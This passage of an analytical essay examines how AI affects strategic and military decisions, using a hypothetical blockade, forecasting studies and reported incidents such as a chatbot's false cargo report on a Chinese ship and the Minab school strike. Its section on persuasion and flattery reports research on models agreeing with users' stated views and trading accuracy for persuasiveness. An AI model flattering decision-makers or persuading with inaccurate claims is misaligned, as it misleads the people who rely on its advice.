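(0.8 − 0.3)S − (0.3 − 0.05)C = 0.5S − 0.25C.

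The blockade is the better choice as long as C is less than twice S. A minister who sets C equal to S will vote for it, and a colleague who sets C at three times S will vote against it, even if both accept every forecast. Suppose better analysis raises the chance of a clash under a blockade from 0.3 to 0.4. The blockade is then the better choice only if C is less than about 1.4 times S. A third minister, who sets C at 1.5 times S, switches to voting against it, but the other two don't change their votes. The improved forecast was worth having, but its effect on each vote depended on how the minister weighed C against S, which data can't determine.

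Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do best where data is plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. They expect people to do better in strategy and command, where data is sparse and judgment is difficult. In intelligence and planning, data is plentiful but goals are contested, so they recommend that people use AI and check it closely. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), adds that war may lack the good data and clear judgment that AI prediction depends on.

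Their account predates modern language models, which can forecast one-off events from news reports and set out the trade-offs between aims. People may therefore have less of an advantage over AI when data is sparse than they did in 2020. But even if a model argues persuasively that reassuring an ally matters more than stopping missiles, the ministers still have to make that choice and answer to voters for it.

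### Reading more than a staff can

AI can read more than human analysts can, but this is of limited help with the blockade because there are few documents to read. At ten minutes per document, the 300 cables and reports on the rival's shipping would take one analyst 50 hours, or five analysts ten hours each. The gain is much larger with an archive of 30,000 port records in several languages, which would take one person 125 working weeks.

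*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post in the forecaster's newsletter Telling the Future, says that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take the post's author a week. To answer recent tournament questions, a system from the company Preseen interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The author works with Preseen and so has an interest in its success. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar system built by the company FutureSearch. When asked whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040, the system read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7% and listed its reasons.

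These examples show how fast the systems read, but not how often they miss the most important item. Suppose one of the 300 cables contains the rival's private offer to talk, and the model's summary leaves it out. An official who checks 30 cables at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. She would do better to ask for every cable that mentions talks, mediators or a pause in shipments, and read those herself. But this works only if the offer uses language that she or the model connects with negotiation. With only 300 cables, the cabinet's staff should probably read them all and use the model as a second reader.

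### How well AI forecasts

Forecasting is easier to test because the outcomes eventually become known. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people recruited online to make six forecasts, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. They randomly assigned each person one of three AI assistants. The first ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading language model, and had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The second used the same model but had instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The third, used by the control group, ran on an older, weaker model and didn't give forecasts.

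The average error, on a standardised scale, was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the deliberately biased one (28% lower). Surprisingly, bad advice helped as much as good advice, largely because of a question about the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the improvements were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the biased one. On the refugee question, which most resembles policy work, the good assistant halved the error, from 0.71 to 0.34. The biased assistant, whose own forecast was nearly six times the true figure, barely changed the error.

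Part of the benefit may have come from preventing wild guesses. Before the researchers trimmed the data, extreme answers made group averages on some questions differ by as much as a thousandfold. A ministry's analysts already know roughly how many ships pass through a strait each month, so an assistant might help them less than it helped these volunteers.

Newer systems forecast without a person's help, and the best now compete with experts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters on its benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. On questions from prediction markets and similar platforms,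 it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are substantial. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute itself says its statistical adjustment for the gap gets less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams did better than individuals in earlier trials. Some of the "market" questions were closer to record lookups than forecasts, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

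Another problem is that forecasters can copy the market. ForecastBench gives them the current market price for these questions, and one earlier model's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none had reliably beaten the price. These included the superforecasters' median, so the result isn't evidence that people were better than models. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well anyone forecasts without a market to consult, as the cabinet must if its blockade plan is secret.

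Results from direct forecasting contests between humans and AI are mixed and have changed quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in four consecutive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the professionals won all four, and that chance could plausibly explain only the narrowest win. In May 2026, the professionals still ranked above individual bots on Metaculus's leaderboard. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of nearly all of several hundred entrants. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months.

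On public questions with short horizons, the best AI systems now seem to forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, though it is still unclear whether they match the best human teams. Cost may matter more to a government than a small difference in accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. For the price of one human forecast, the cabinet's staff could ask more than a thousand related questions about insurers, ports, oil prices and the movements of individual warships. Governments have started to buy such forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government.

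### More options, tested more often

Staffs usually bring ministers only a few options because each one takes days to prepare. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, expect AI agents to remove that limit. They picture agents for intelligence, logistics and planning that revise a war plan overnight, compare options, and give human planners a list of proposed changes and new risks in the morning. Two of the three authors disclose that they are executives at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon. The article gives no measurements to support its predictions.

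For the blockade, a model could quickly add options such as inspecting only ships from two ports, pressuring the companies that insure the vessels, and privately approaching the rival's president. It could also list what would have to be true for each option to work. Limited inspections, for instance, fail if the missiles can travel by land.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a trial in which management consultants with AI help completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on tasks that suited the software. On a task just beyond the software's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than consultants without AI. A language model is probably suited to listing options for a blockade, but it may not be suited to judging whether the rival's navy would obey an order to ram an inspection ship, and both answers would look equally polished.

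A longer list of options can also help with biases in how people choose. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, considers a city deciding between a park, a commercial centre and housing. Officials may settle on the first option they see, or on the one that fits their existing beliefs about planning. Van Rooy suggests that the software offer a varied set of options and explain how each serves the stated goals. The example is hypothetical and has no trial data to support it. The software could also easily show each minister the options in a different order.

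The main difficulty is ministers' limited attention. If they spend 15 minutes on each of 12 options, they need three hours before they start comparing them. In practice an official or a piece of software will shorten the list, and will have as much influence as the staff who once wrote only three options.

### Objections to the favoured plan

A junior official who tells the prime minister that her plan will fail may damage his career, so officials often keep quiet. An AI system does not face this risk, and it can produce the case against a plan as readily as the case for it.

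Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) explored this idea in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. They took technology and regional experts through an invented crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. They offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. The study reports what the experts expected to happen but doesn't measure whether an assistant improved any decision.

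Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that an AI assistant could counter groupthink by arguing against the preferred strategy and checking that leaders had considered the main alternatives. But if leaders trusted it too much, they might all converge on its recommendation, which would make groupthink worse. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A minister who would contradict a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict Kissinger or an AI.

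The order of events in the meeting could therefore determine whether the AI improves the ministers' thinking or replaces it. If ministers write down their own views before reading the AI's objections, the objections can expose a weak assumption in those views. If the meeting opens with the AI's recommendation, the ministers will spend most of their time reacting to it. They should also ask for the strongest case against every option, since asking only for the case against the blockade would make sanctions look better by default.

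Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that the richest agencies will probably have the best AI systems, and that a system may reflect the assumptions of its developers. If only the defence ministry can afford a good one, a tool meant to challenge the cabinet's thinking could strengthen the ministry that already favours force. The risk would be smaller if the foreign ministry ran its own model with the same documents, although the two models could still share blind spots if they came from the same company.

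Ministers can easily ignore objections they asked an AI to raise, whereas a human dissenter can keep pressing the question, gather allies or resign. The AI's objections will influence the decision only if someone at the meeting is responsible for answering them before the vote.

### Time saved on staff work

In the most striking military example, Probasco found through interviews that a corps using Maven needed about one-hundredth as many people as a 2003 targeting cell. Civilian trials show smaller gains. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites increases of about 30% or more for inexperienced customer-support staff, and 26% more completed tasks across 4,867 software developers, with junior developers gaining most.

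None of these figures is evidence that anyone spent the saved time deliberating. The consultants did more tasks, the developers completed more code, and a headquarters that can process targets faster tends to strike more of them. An organisation that wants its staff to think for longer has to forbid them from using the time to produce more. If a model saves the cabinet's staff ten hours of drafting, an official could use those hours to read 60 of the original cables, but only if her superior doesn't ask for two more briefing papers instead.

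AI can also take up time. Before they would trust the assistant, the experts in the Carnegie workshop wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended a particular action. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect leaders to spend time checking the data AI produces and working out whether, for example, a video of an arrested president is genuine. They think the extra time could be worthwhile if it leads to better decisions, though it could also let the adversary take the initiative.

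Crises usually push decision-makers to act quickly. In *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*, his testimony to the US Senate, Jensen imagined a Cuban missile crisis in 2030 in which all sides used AI. He expected that they would tend to speed up even when it would be wiser to slow down. For the blockade decision, faster staff work is most valuable if the cabinet sets the time of its vote in advance and keeps to it even when the papers arrive early.

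### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

Most of the comparisons so far have been between people with AI and people without it. A stricter test compares people with AI against whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this test to 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update released in October 2026, covers experiments with generative AI, which includes language models. Both papers use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can combine results from different kinds of tests.

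| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

A g of 0.53 is a considerable improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people working alone. But on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This finding held with newer AI and almost entirely different experiments.

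In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, because they overruled it too often when it was right. With photographs of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Across the 2024 data, people with AI did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI (effect size +0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

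This result is a problem for human approval in targeting. If software recognises launchers better than officers do, having an officer approve each identification could lower accuracy, though there may be legal and moral reasons to keep the approval. The result is less of a problem for AI advice to a cabinet, because no government is proposing to let software declare a blockade by itself. That advice should be judged against ministers working without AI, and by that comparison the average result is clearly positive.

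The type of task also matters. In the 2024 study, human-AI pairs showed a loss when they chose from a fixed set of answers (−0.27) and a possible gain when they created something (+0.19, not distinguishable from zero). This favours using AI to draft options rather than to choose one. The 2026 update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work, which is consistent with having AI make forecasts while ministers set aims. But this finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

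Both analyses found very large differences between experiments, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular use. Another weakness of the update is that AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### How leaders learn when to trust the advice

If the gain depends on knowing when to trust the AI, people need a way to learn that. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that in most of the experiments, participants were never told whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when participants also got feedback, and with worse results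 when they didn't. An explanation may sound equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, so people need to see the outcomes to tell the difference.

A cabinet gets almost no such feedback on blockades. But it could get plenty on smaller questions if its staff recorded the AI's forecasts about elections, ceasefires and oil prices for a year before any crisis. After 200 resolved forecasts, they would know whether events the AI rates 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Chivvis and Kavanagh similarly conclude that leaders' training and earlier experience with a system could decide whether it helps or harms them. Ministers change jobs often, so each new cabinet would need the training again.

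### A crisis without precedent

A good record on questions with known answers is evidence of skill, but most tournament questions ask whether something will happen, and the cabinet needs to know what will happen if it imposes the blockade. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier and that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts there expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

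Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because governments don't impose blockades at random. Suppose governments face a hostile rival in 20 of 100 crises and a cautious one in the other 80. Hostile rivals go to war half the time and cautious ones a tenth of the time, whether or not there is a blockade. Governments blockade 16 of the hostile rivals and 10 of the cautious ones.

| | Blockades | Wars after a blockade | No blockade | Wars without one |
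|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rival | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Cautious rival | 10 | 1 | 70 | 7 |
| All | 26 | 9 (35%) | 74 | 9 (12%) |

War looks almost three times as likely after a blockade, even though the blockades had no effect. A forecaster who knows how hostile the rival is can correct for this, but real cabinets have far fewer than 100 comparable cases and many more differences to consider. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. Real crises cannot be replayed, and *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) points out that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy and that nobody can know afterwards what would have happened otherwise.

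The outcome of one crisis is also weak evidence of who advised well. If one adviser put the chance of a clash at 20% and another at 40%, a clash would favour the second adviser's estimate by two to one, and no clash would favour the first's by only four to three. Either adviser could also have reasoned badly and been right by luck.

Unlike a tournament question, a rival can also react to the forecast. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, an intelligent adversary will try to change the problem. A rival who learns that the cabinet's model tracks tanker movements can keep the tankers in port and send the missiles by truck.

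Human experts face the same difficulties, so none of this shows that they would do better. It does suggest using AI forecasts for the parts of the crisis that resemble ordinary questions, such as whether insurers will withdraw cover this week or whether a particular frigate will leave port by Friday. These questions have many precedents and are answered quickly, so the cabinet can score the forecasts while the crisis is still going on. The question of whether the rival's president would see the blockade as a bluff or as the start of a war has few precedents and no quick answer. Even if the system has an excellent record, a figure of 23% on that question deserves much less confidence than its precision implies.

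## How AI can make strategic decisions worse

A false claim usually passes through several people before it reaches a minister, and any of them could notice the error. AI can make a decision worse by producing the false claim or by making those people less likely to question it. Anonymous officials describe both problems in two incidents from the war with Iran: an intelligence report about a Chinese ship and a strike on a school.

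### How an error reaches the cabinet

A language model searching a database finds an outdated record as easily as one that an analyst checked last week. Suppose the cabinet's staff have a nine-year-old record of a missile warehouse in the rival's northern port. A fertiliser company now owns the building, but nobody has updated the record. One remedy is to give every record a date and a source, and to block its use after a certain age until someone has checked it again.

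The model summarises the record along with 300 cables and produces the sentence "The rival ships its missiles from the northern port." The sentence is clear and unqualified, but it omits the date that would have made a reader suspicious. Staff could require that each factual sentence link to its source document and that any AI-written text be labelled. The links are useless if nobody opens them, so an official should at least open those for the claims on which the decision depends.

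Software then ranks the options by how many missiles each would probably stop. A blockade of the northern port comes first. Searching trucks at the land border comes ninth, and the page lists only the top five, so one old record has removed an option that might have worked better. To catch this, staff can repeat the ranking several times, leaving out a different important fact each time. If the blockade falls from first place to sixth when they leave out the warehouse record, they should check that record.

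A senior official reviews the paper. She knows the region and might have doubted the claim if she had started from the cables, but she starts from a finished draft and sees nothing odd in it. This is automation bias. Writing down her own view before opening the draft would better protect her.

The prime minister reads on a single page that two analysts and a senior official support the blockade. All three relied on the same record, but they appear to have confirmed the assessment separately. The page should show how many independent sources support the main claim and how old those sources are.

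### The report on the Chinese ship

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays a September 2026 CNN story that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. A special operations analyst had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

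According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship before anyone looked at the report more closely. Officials then discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation.

This account relies on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the boarding party. The Pentagon and the special operations command in Hawaii that supplied the manifest information didn't respond to CNN. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Outsiders can't verify the first claim without knowing what the cargo was, and the second is a guess about how China would have reacted.

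It is also unclear what the chatbot did wrong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a hallucination, meaning that the model made up its conclusion. Ynetnews reports only that the system reached the wrong conclusion. If the model invented the claim, anyone who opened the manifest could have exposed it. But if the manifest listed something ambiguous, such as a pump used in both civilian and nuclear plants, the analyst would have needed an expert to interpret it.

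The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who receives a chatbot's answer knows to check it, but readers had no such clue once the answer was formatted as an official report. A label stating that AI had drawn the conclusion would have taken almost no effort to add and might have prompted the check days earlier.

The United States had made a similar mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 it accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. If CNN's sources are right, AI let one analyst in 2026 produce an alarming report quickly and made it look thoroughly researched.

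Human review did stop the boarding, but it came very late, and none of the accounts mentions a rule that required it. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The information behind the Minab school strike of 28 February 2026 was probably out of date rather than invented. According to an analysis by legal scholars, summarised in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), the United States had by late November neither acknowledged the strike nor credibly shown that anyone else was responsible. By then, a UN fact-finding mission had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime.

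Sources disagree on how many people died. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in April Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, while Bloomberg counts 123 children. Iranian state media have reported 168 children and 14 teachers.

The evidence that the targeting data was outdated is fairly strong. Years before the strike, satellite images showed a playground at the site, as well as walls and separate entrances that divided it from the old Revolutionary Guards compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that an analyst noted some of these changes as early as 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the information never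 reached the people who needed it and the database still listed the site as military.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) points to a second failure, which CNN reported in July. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts about old information, and that commanders set them aside because they wanted to move quickly. Much of the intelligence on the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated their information on mobile and more threatening sites first, leaving fixed ones like the school for later. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

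An alert that appears on hundreds of targets doesn't help an officer much in finding the one that is a school. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, an officer who took it seriously would have had to recheck all 600 or delay the attack. An alert that combined the age of the record with visible changes on the ground, such as a new wall, would have flagged far fewer sites.

AI's role is much less certain. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* explains more specifically that Central Command's staff apparently expected Maven to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and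 that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Other reporting describes a smaller role for AI. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* adds that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target, contrary to widespread early reports. No public evidence suggests that any system decided on its own to attack the school. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation, which officials had for months described as almost complete. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections, while the Pentagon said the inquiry was continuing.

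Bloomberg reports that staff trusted software that gave no warning, while CNN reports that commanders ignored a warning from a different platform. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. An extra automated check would help staff who were waiting for a warning, but it wouldn't stop a commander from dismissing one because the attack starts the next day.

Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* quotes Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as saying that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and that human error was the likely cause. He also said that Palantir had responded by building additional AI to double-check work outside the part of the process the company owns. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* describes these tools as looking for inconsistencies and gaps in the original intelligence that human reviewers missed. Palantir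 hasn't published test results for them, such as how many of the outdated records from February they would have caught or how many false alarms they would have raised.

Sankar also said that one person can now finish in four hours a task that once took 50 people two weeks. If those people worked 40 hours a week, the labour has fallen from 4,000 hours to four. He argues that AI makes safety checks more consistent, which is plausible for written checks. But some of the 50 people might have noticed something the written checks didn't cover, such as a playground.

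In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Crootof compares the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan: one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The comparison supports her view that the Pentagon's practices are the main problem. But the software can still contribute, because a headquarters with weak checks can make more mistakes when it can process more targets.

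Shabibi found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Airwars documented 64 strikes there in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after, according to Banner and Backbone's summary. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 per strike to about 0.5. The US military loosened its targeting rules in the same period and let less senior officers approve strikes, so the figures can't show that Maven caused the increase.

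### Why reviewers defer

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make what psychologists call an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation despite other evidence, as the officials who believed the ship report did. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff who relied on Maven made this error.

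Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some participants received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers described the analyst or system as either highly competent or less so.

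People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. People also relied more on advice when the task was difficult and when the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

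This finding suggests that a ministry that gives everyone a half-day course on AI could move complete beginners into the most credulous group. The experiment can't show that a short course would do this, because it compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone. The participants were also members of the public who faced no consequences for shooting down the wrong aircraft, so trained officers might behave differently.

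In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In one puzzle of this type, a radio and its battery cost $110 together, and the radio costs $100 more than the battery. Many people say the battery costs $10, but it costs $5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

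In the first of three experiments, people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Across all three, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 73% of the time and overruled them about 20% of the time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they had followed its wrong answers.

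The second experiment gave people 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure lowered accuracy among those working alone, and a correct chatbot made up for some of the loss. When the chatbot was wrong, people under time pressure were about 12 percentage points less likely to correct it. A commander in a hurry is therefore less likely to catch bad advice, even though good advice is more useful then.

On these figures, using a chatbot that is right with probability *p* changes accuracy by 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points on average, so it helps whenever *p* is above 0.375. But this calculation gives gains and losses equal weight. If each point lost matters ten times as much as each point gained, perhaps because a mistake could mean boarding another country's ship, the chatbot has to be right about 86% of the time to be worth using. The participants were also solving short puzzles with one correct answer,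 while an intelligence officer can phone a colleague or ask for another satellite pass.

### Persuasion and flattery

A persuasive AI system can mislead even a careful reviewer. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems changed people's minds more than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which is stronger evidence of persuasion than a survey answer.

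A more persuasive AI is not necessarily a more accurate one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British participants. The models persuaded mainly by filling their arguments with facts and figures. The training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

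Neither study tested ministers, who have advisers, rivals and weeks to reconsider. But if an AI system can argue for any option more persuasively than the officials at the meeting, a staff member could use it to win approval for an option that should be rejected. A cabinet can reduce this risk by asking for every option to be presented at the same length and in the same format, and by having someone check the figures before the meeting.

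Models can also mislead leaders by agreeing with them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that all of them adjusted their answers to match a user's stated views. Training on human ratings was part of the cause, because raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one.

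*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering model made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair their relationship with the other person. Participants still rated the flattering model's answers as better and trusted it more.

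The conflicts were personal, but a prime minister's dispute with a rival president is similar in some ways. If she tells a model that she favours the blockade and asks for its opinion, it may repeat her view with better arguments. An official can partly avoid this by describing the choice without saying who prefers what, or by asking twice, once as a supporter of the blockade and once as an opponent. If the two recommendations differ, neither is very reliable.

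### Loss of skill and shared models

A ministry that uses AI for years may lose the people who could tell when the AI is wrong. Bainbridge's irony of automation predicted this for pilots, and some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. It looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

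The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. The decline is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and it appeared within months.

People may learn less if they rely on AI while learning a skill. In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Participants who asked the assistant about concepts did better than those who let it write the code. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a junior analyst who always has a model summarise cables may never learn to interpret them. Ministries could have analysts do some work without AI each month, as pilots practise flying by hand, though nobody seems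 to have tested how much practice would be enough.

Relying on one model also makes advisers less independent. Suppose five advisers each judge correctly 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the cabinet follows the majority. The cabinet will then be right about 84% of the time. If all five instead repeat the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, the cabinet will be right only 80% of the time, even though each adviser has become more accurate.

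| | Five independent advisers | Five advisers who repeat one model |
|---|---|---|
| Each adviser is right | 70% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 84% | 80% |
| All five agree on the wrong answer | 0.2% | 20% |

The group has become slightly worse even though every adviser has improved. More seriously, unanimous bad advice is now about 80 times as common. A minister who used to slow down when advisers disagreed would no longer see that warning. Real advisers are never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and often went to the same universities, so the loss in practice would be smaller.

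Buying models from several companies provides less independent advice than one might expect, because different models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A cabinet that wants an independent opinion should therefore have at least one adviser work from the original documents without using AI.

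### Green's objection to oversight rules

Legislators often respond to problems like these by requiring a human to oversee the software. Ben Green thinks this can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

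He argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. The research he reviews suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that their corrections often add errors or biases. He concludes that a government that promises human oversight can adopt a tool that would otherwise look too unreliable, and that when the tool fails, blame falls on the official who approved its output instead of the leaders who bought it.

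Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

*Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) accepts much of this diagnosis but concludes that human oversight should be designed so that it doesn't depend on any one overseer being good at the job. Laux's model is constitutions, which assume that officials may be incompetent or biased and respond with limited terms, collective decisions and courts. For the cabinet, this could mean changing the reviewers regularly and letting outsiders audit their decisions.

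Another reply is that people in the loop do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as slowing a process down, giving someone affected by a decision a person to talk to, and taking responsibility. A judge who rarely improves on an algorithm's accuracy may still be worth having for these reasons. But Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree with Green that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what the person is for, and a person chosen to take responsibility may be badly placed to catch mistakes.

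The ship incident also counts against the strongest version of Green's first claim, because officials found the error when they checked. His evidence comes mostly from routine decisions, such as those on bail and benefits, where reviewers see hundreds of similar cases. An order to board a Chinese ship is rare and alarming enough to make people check it carefully.

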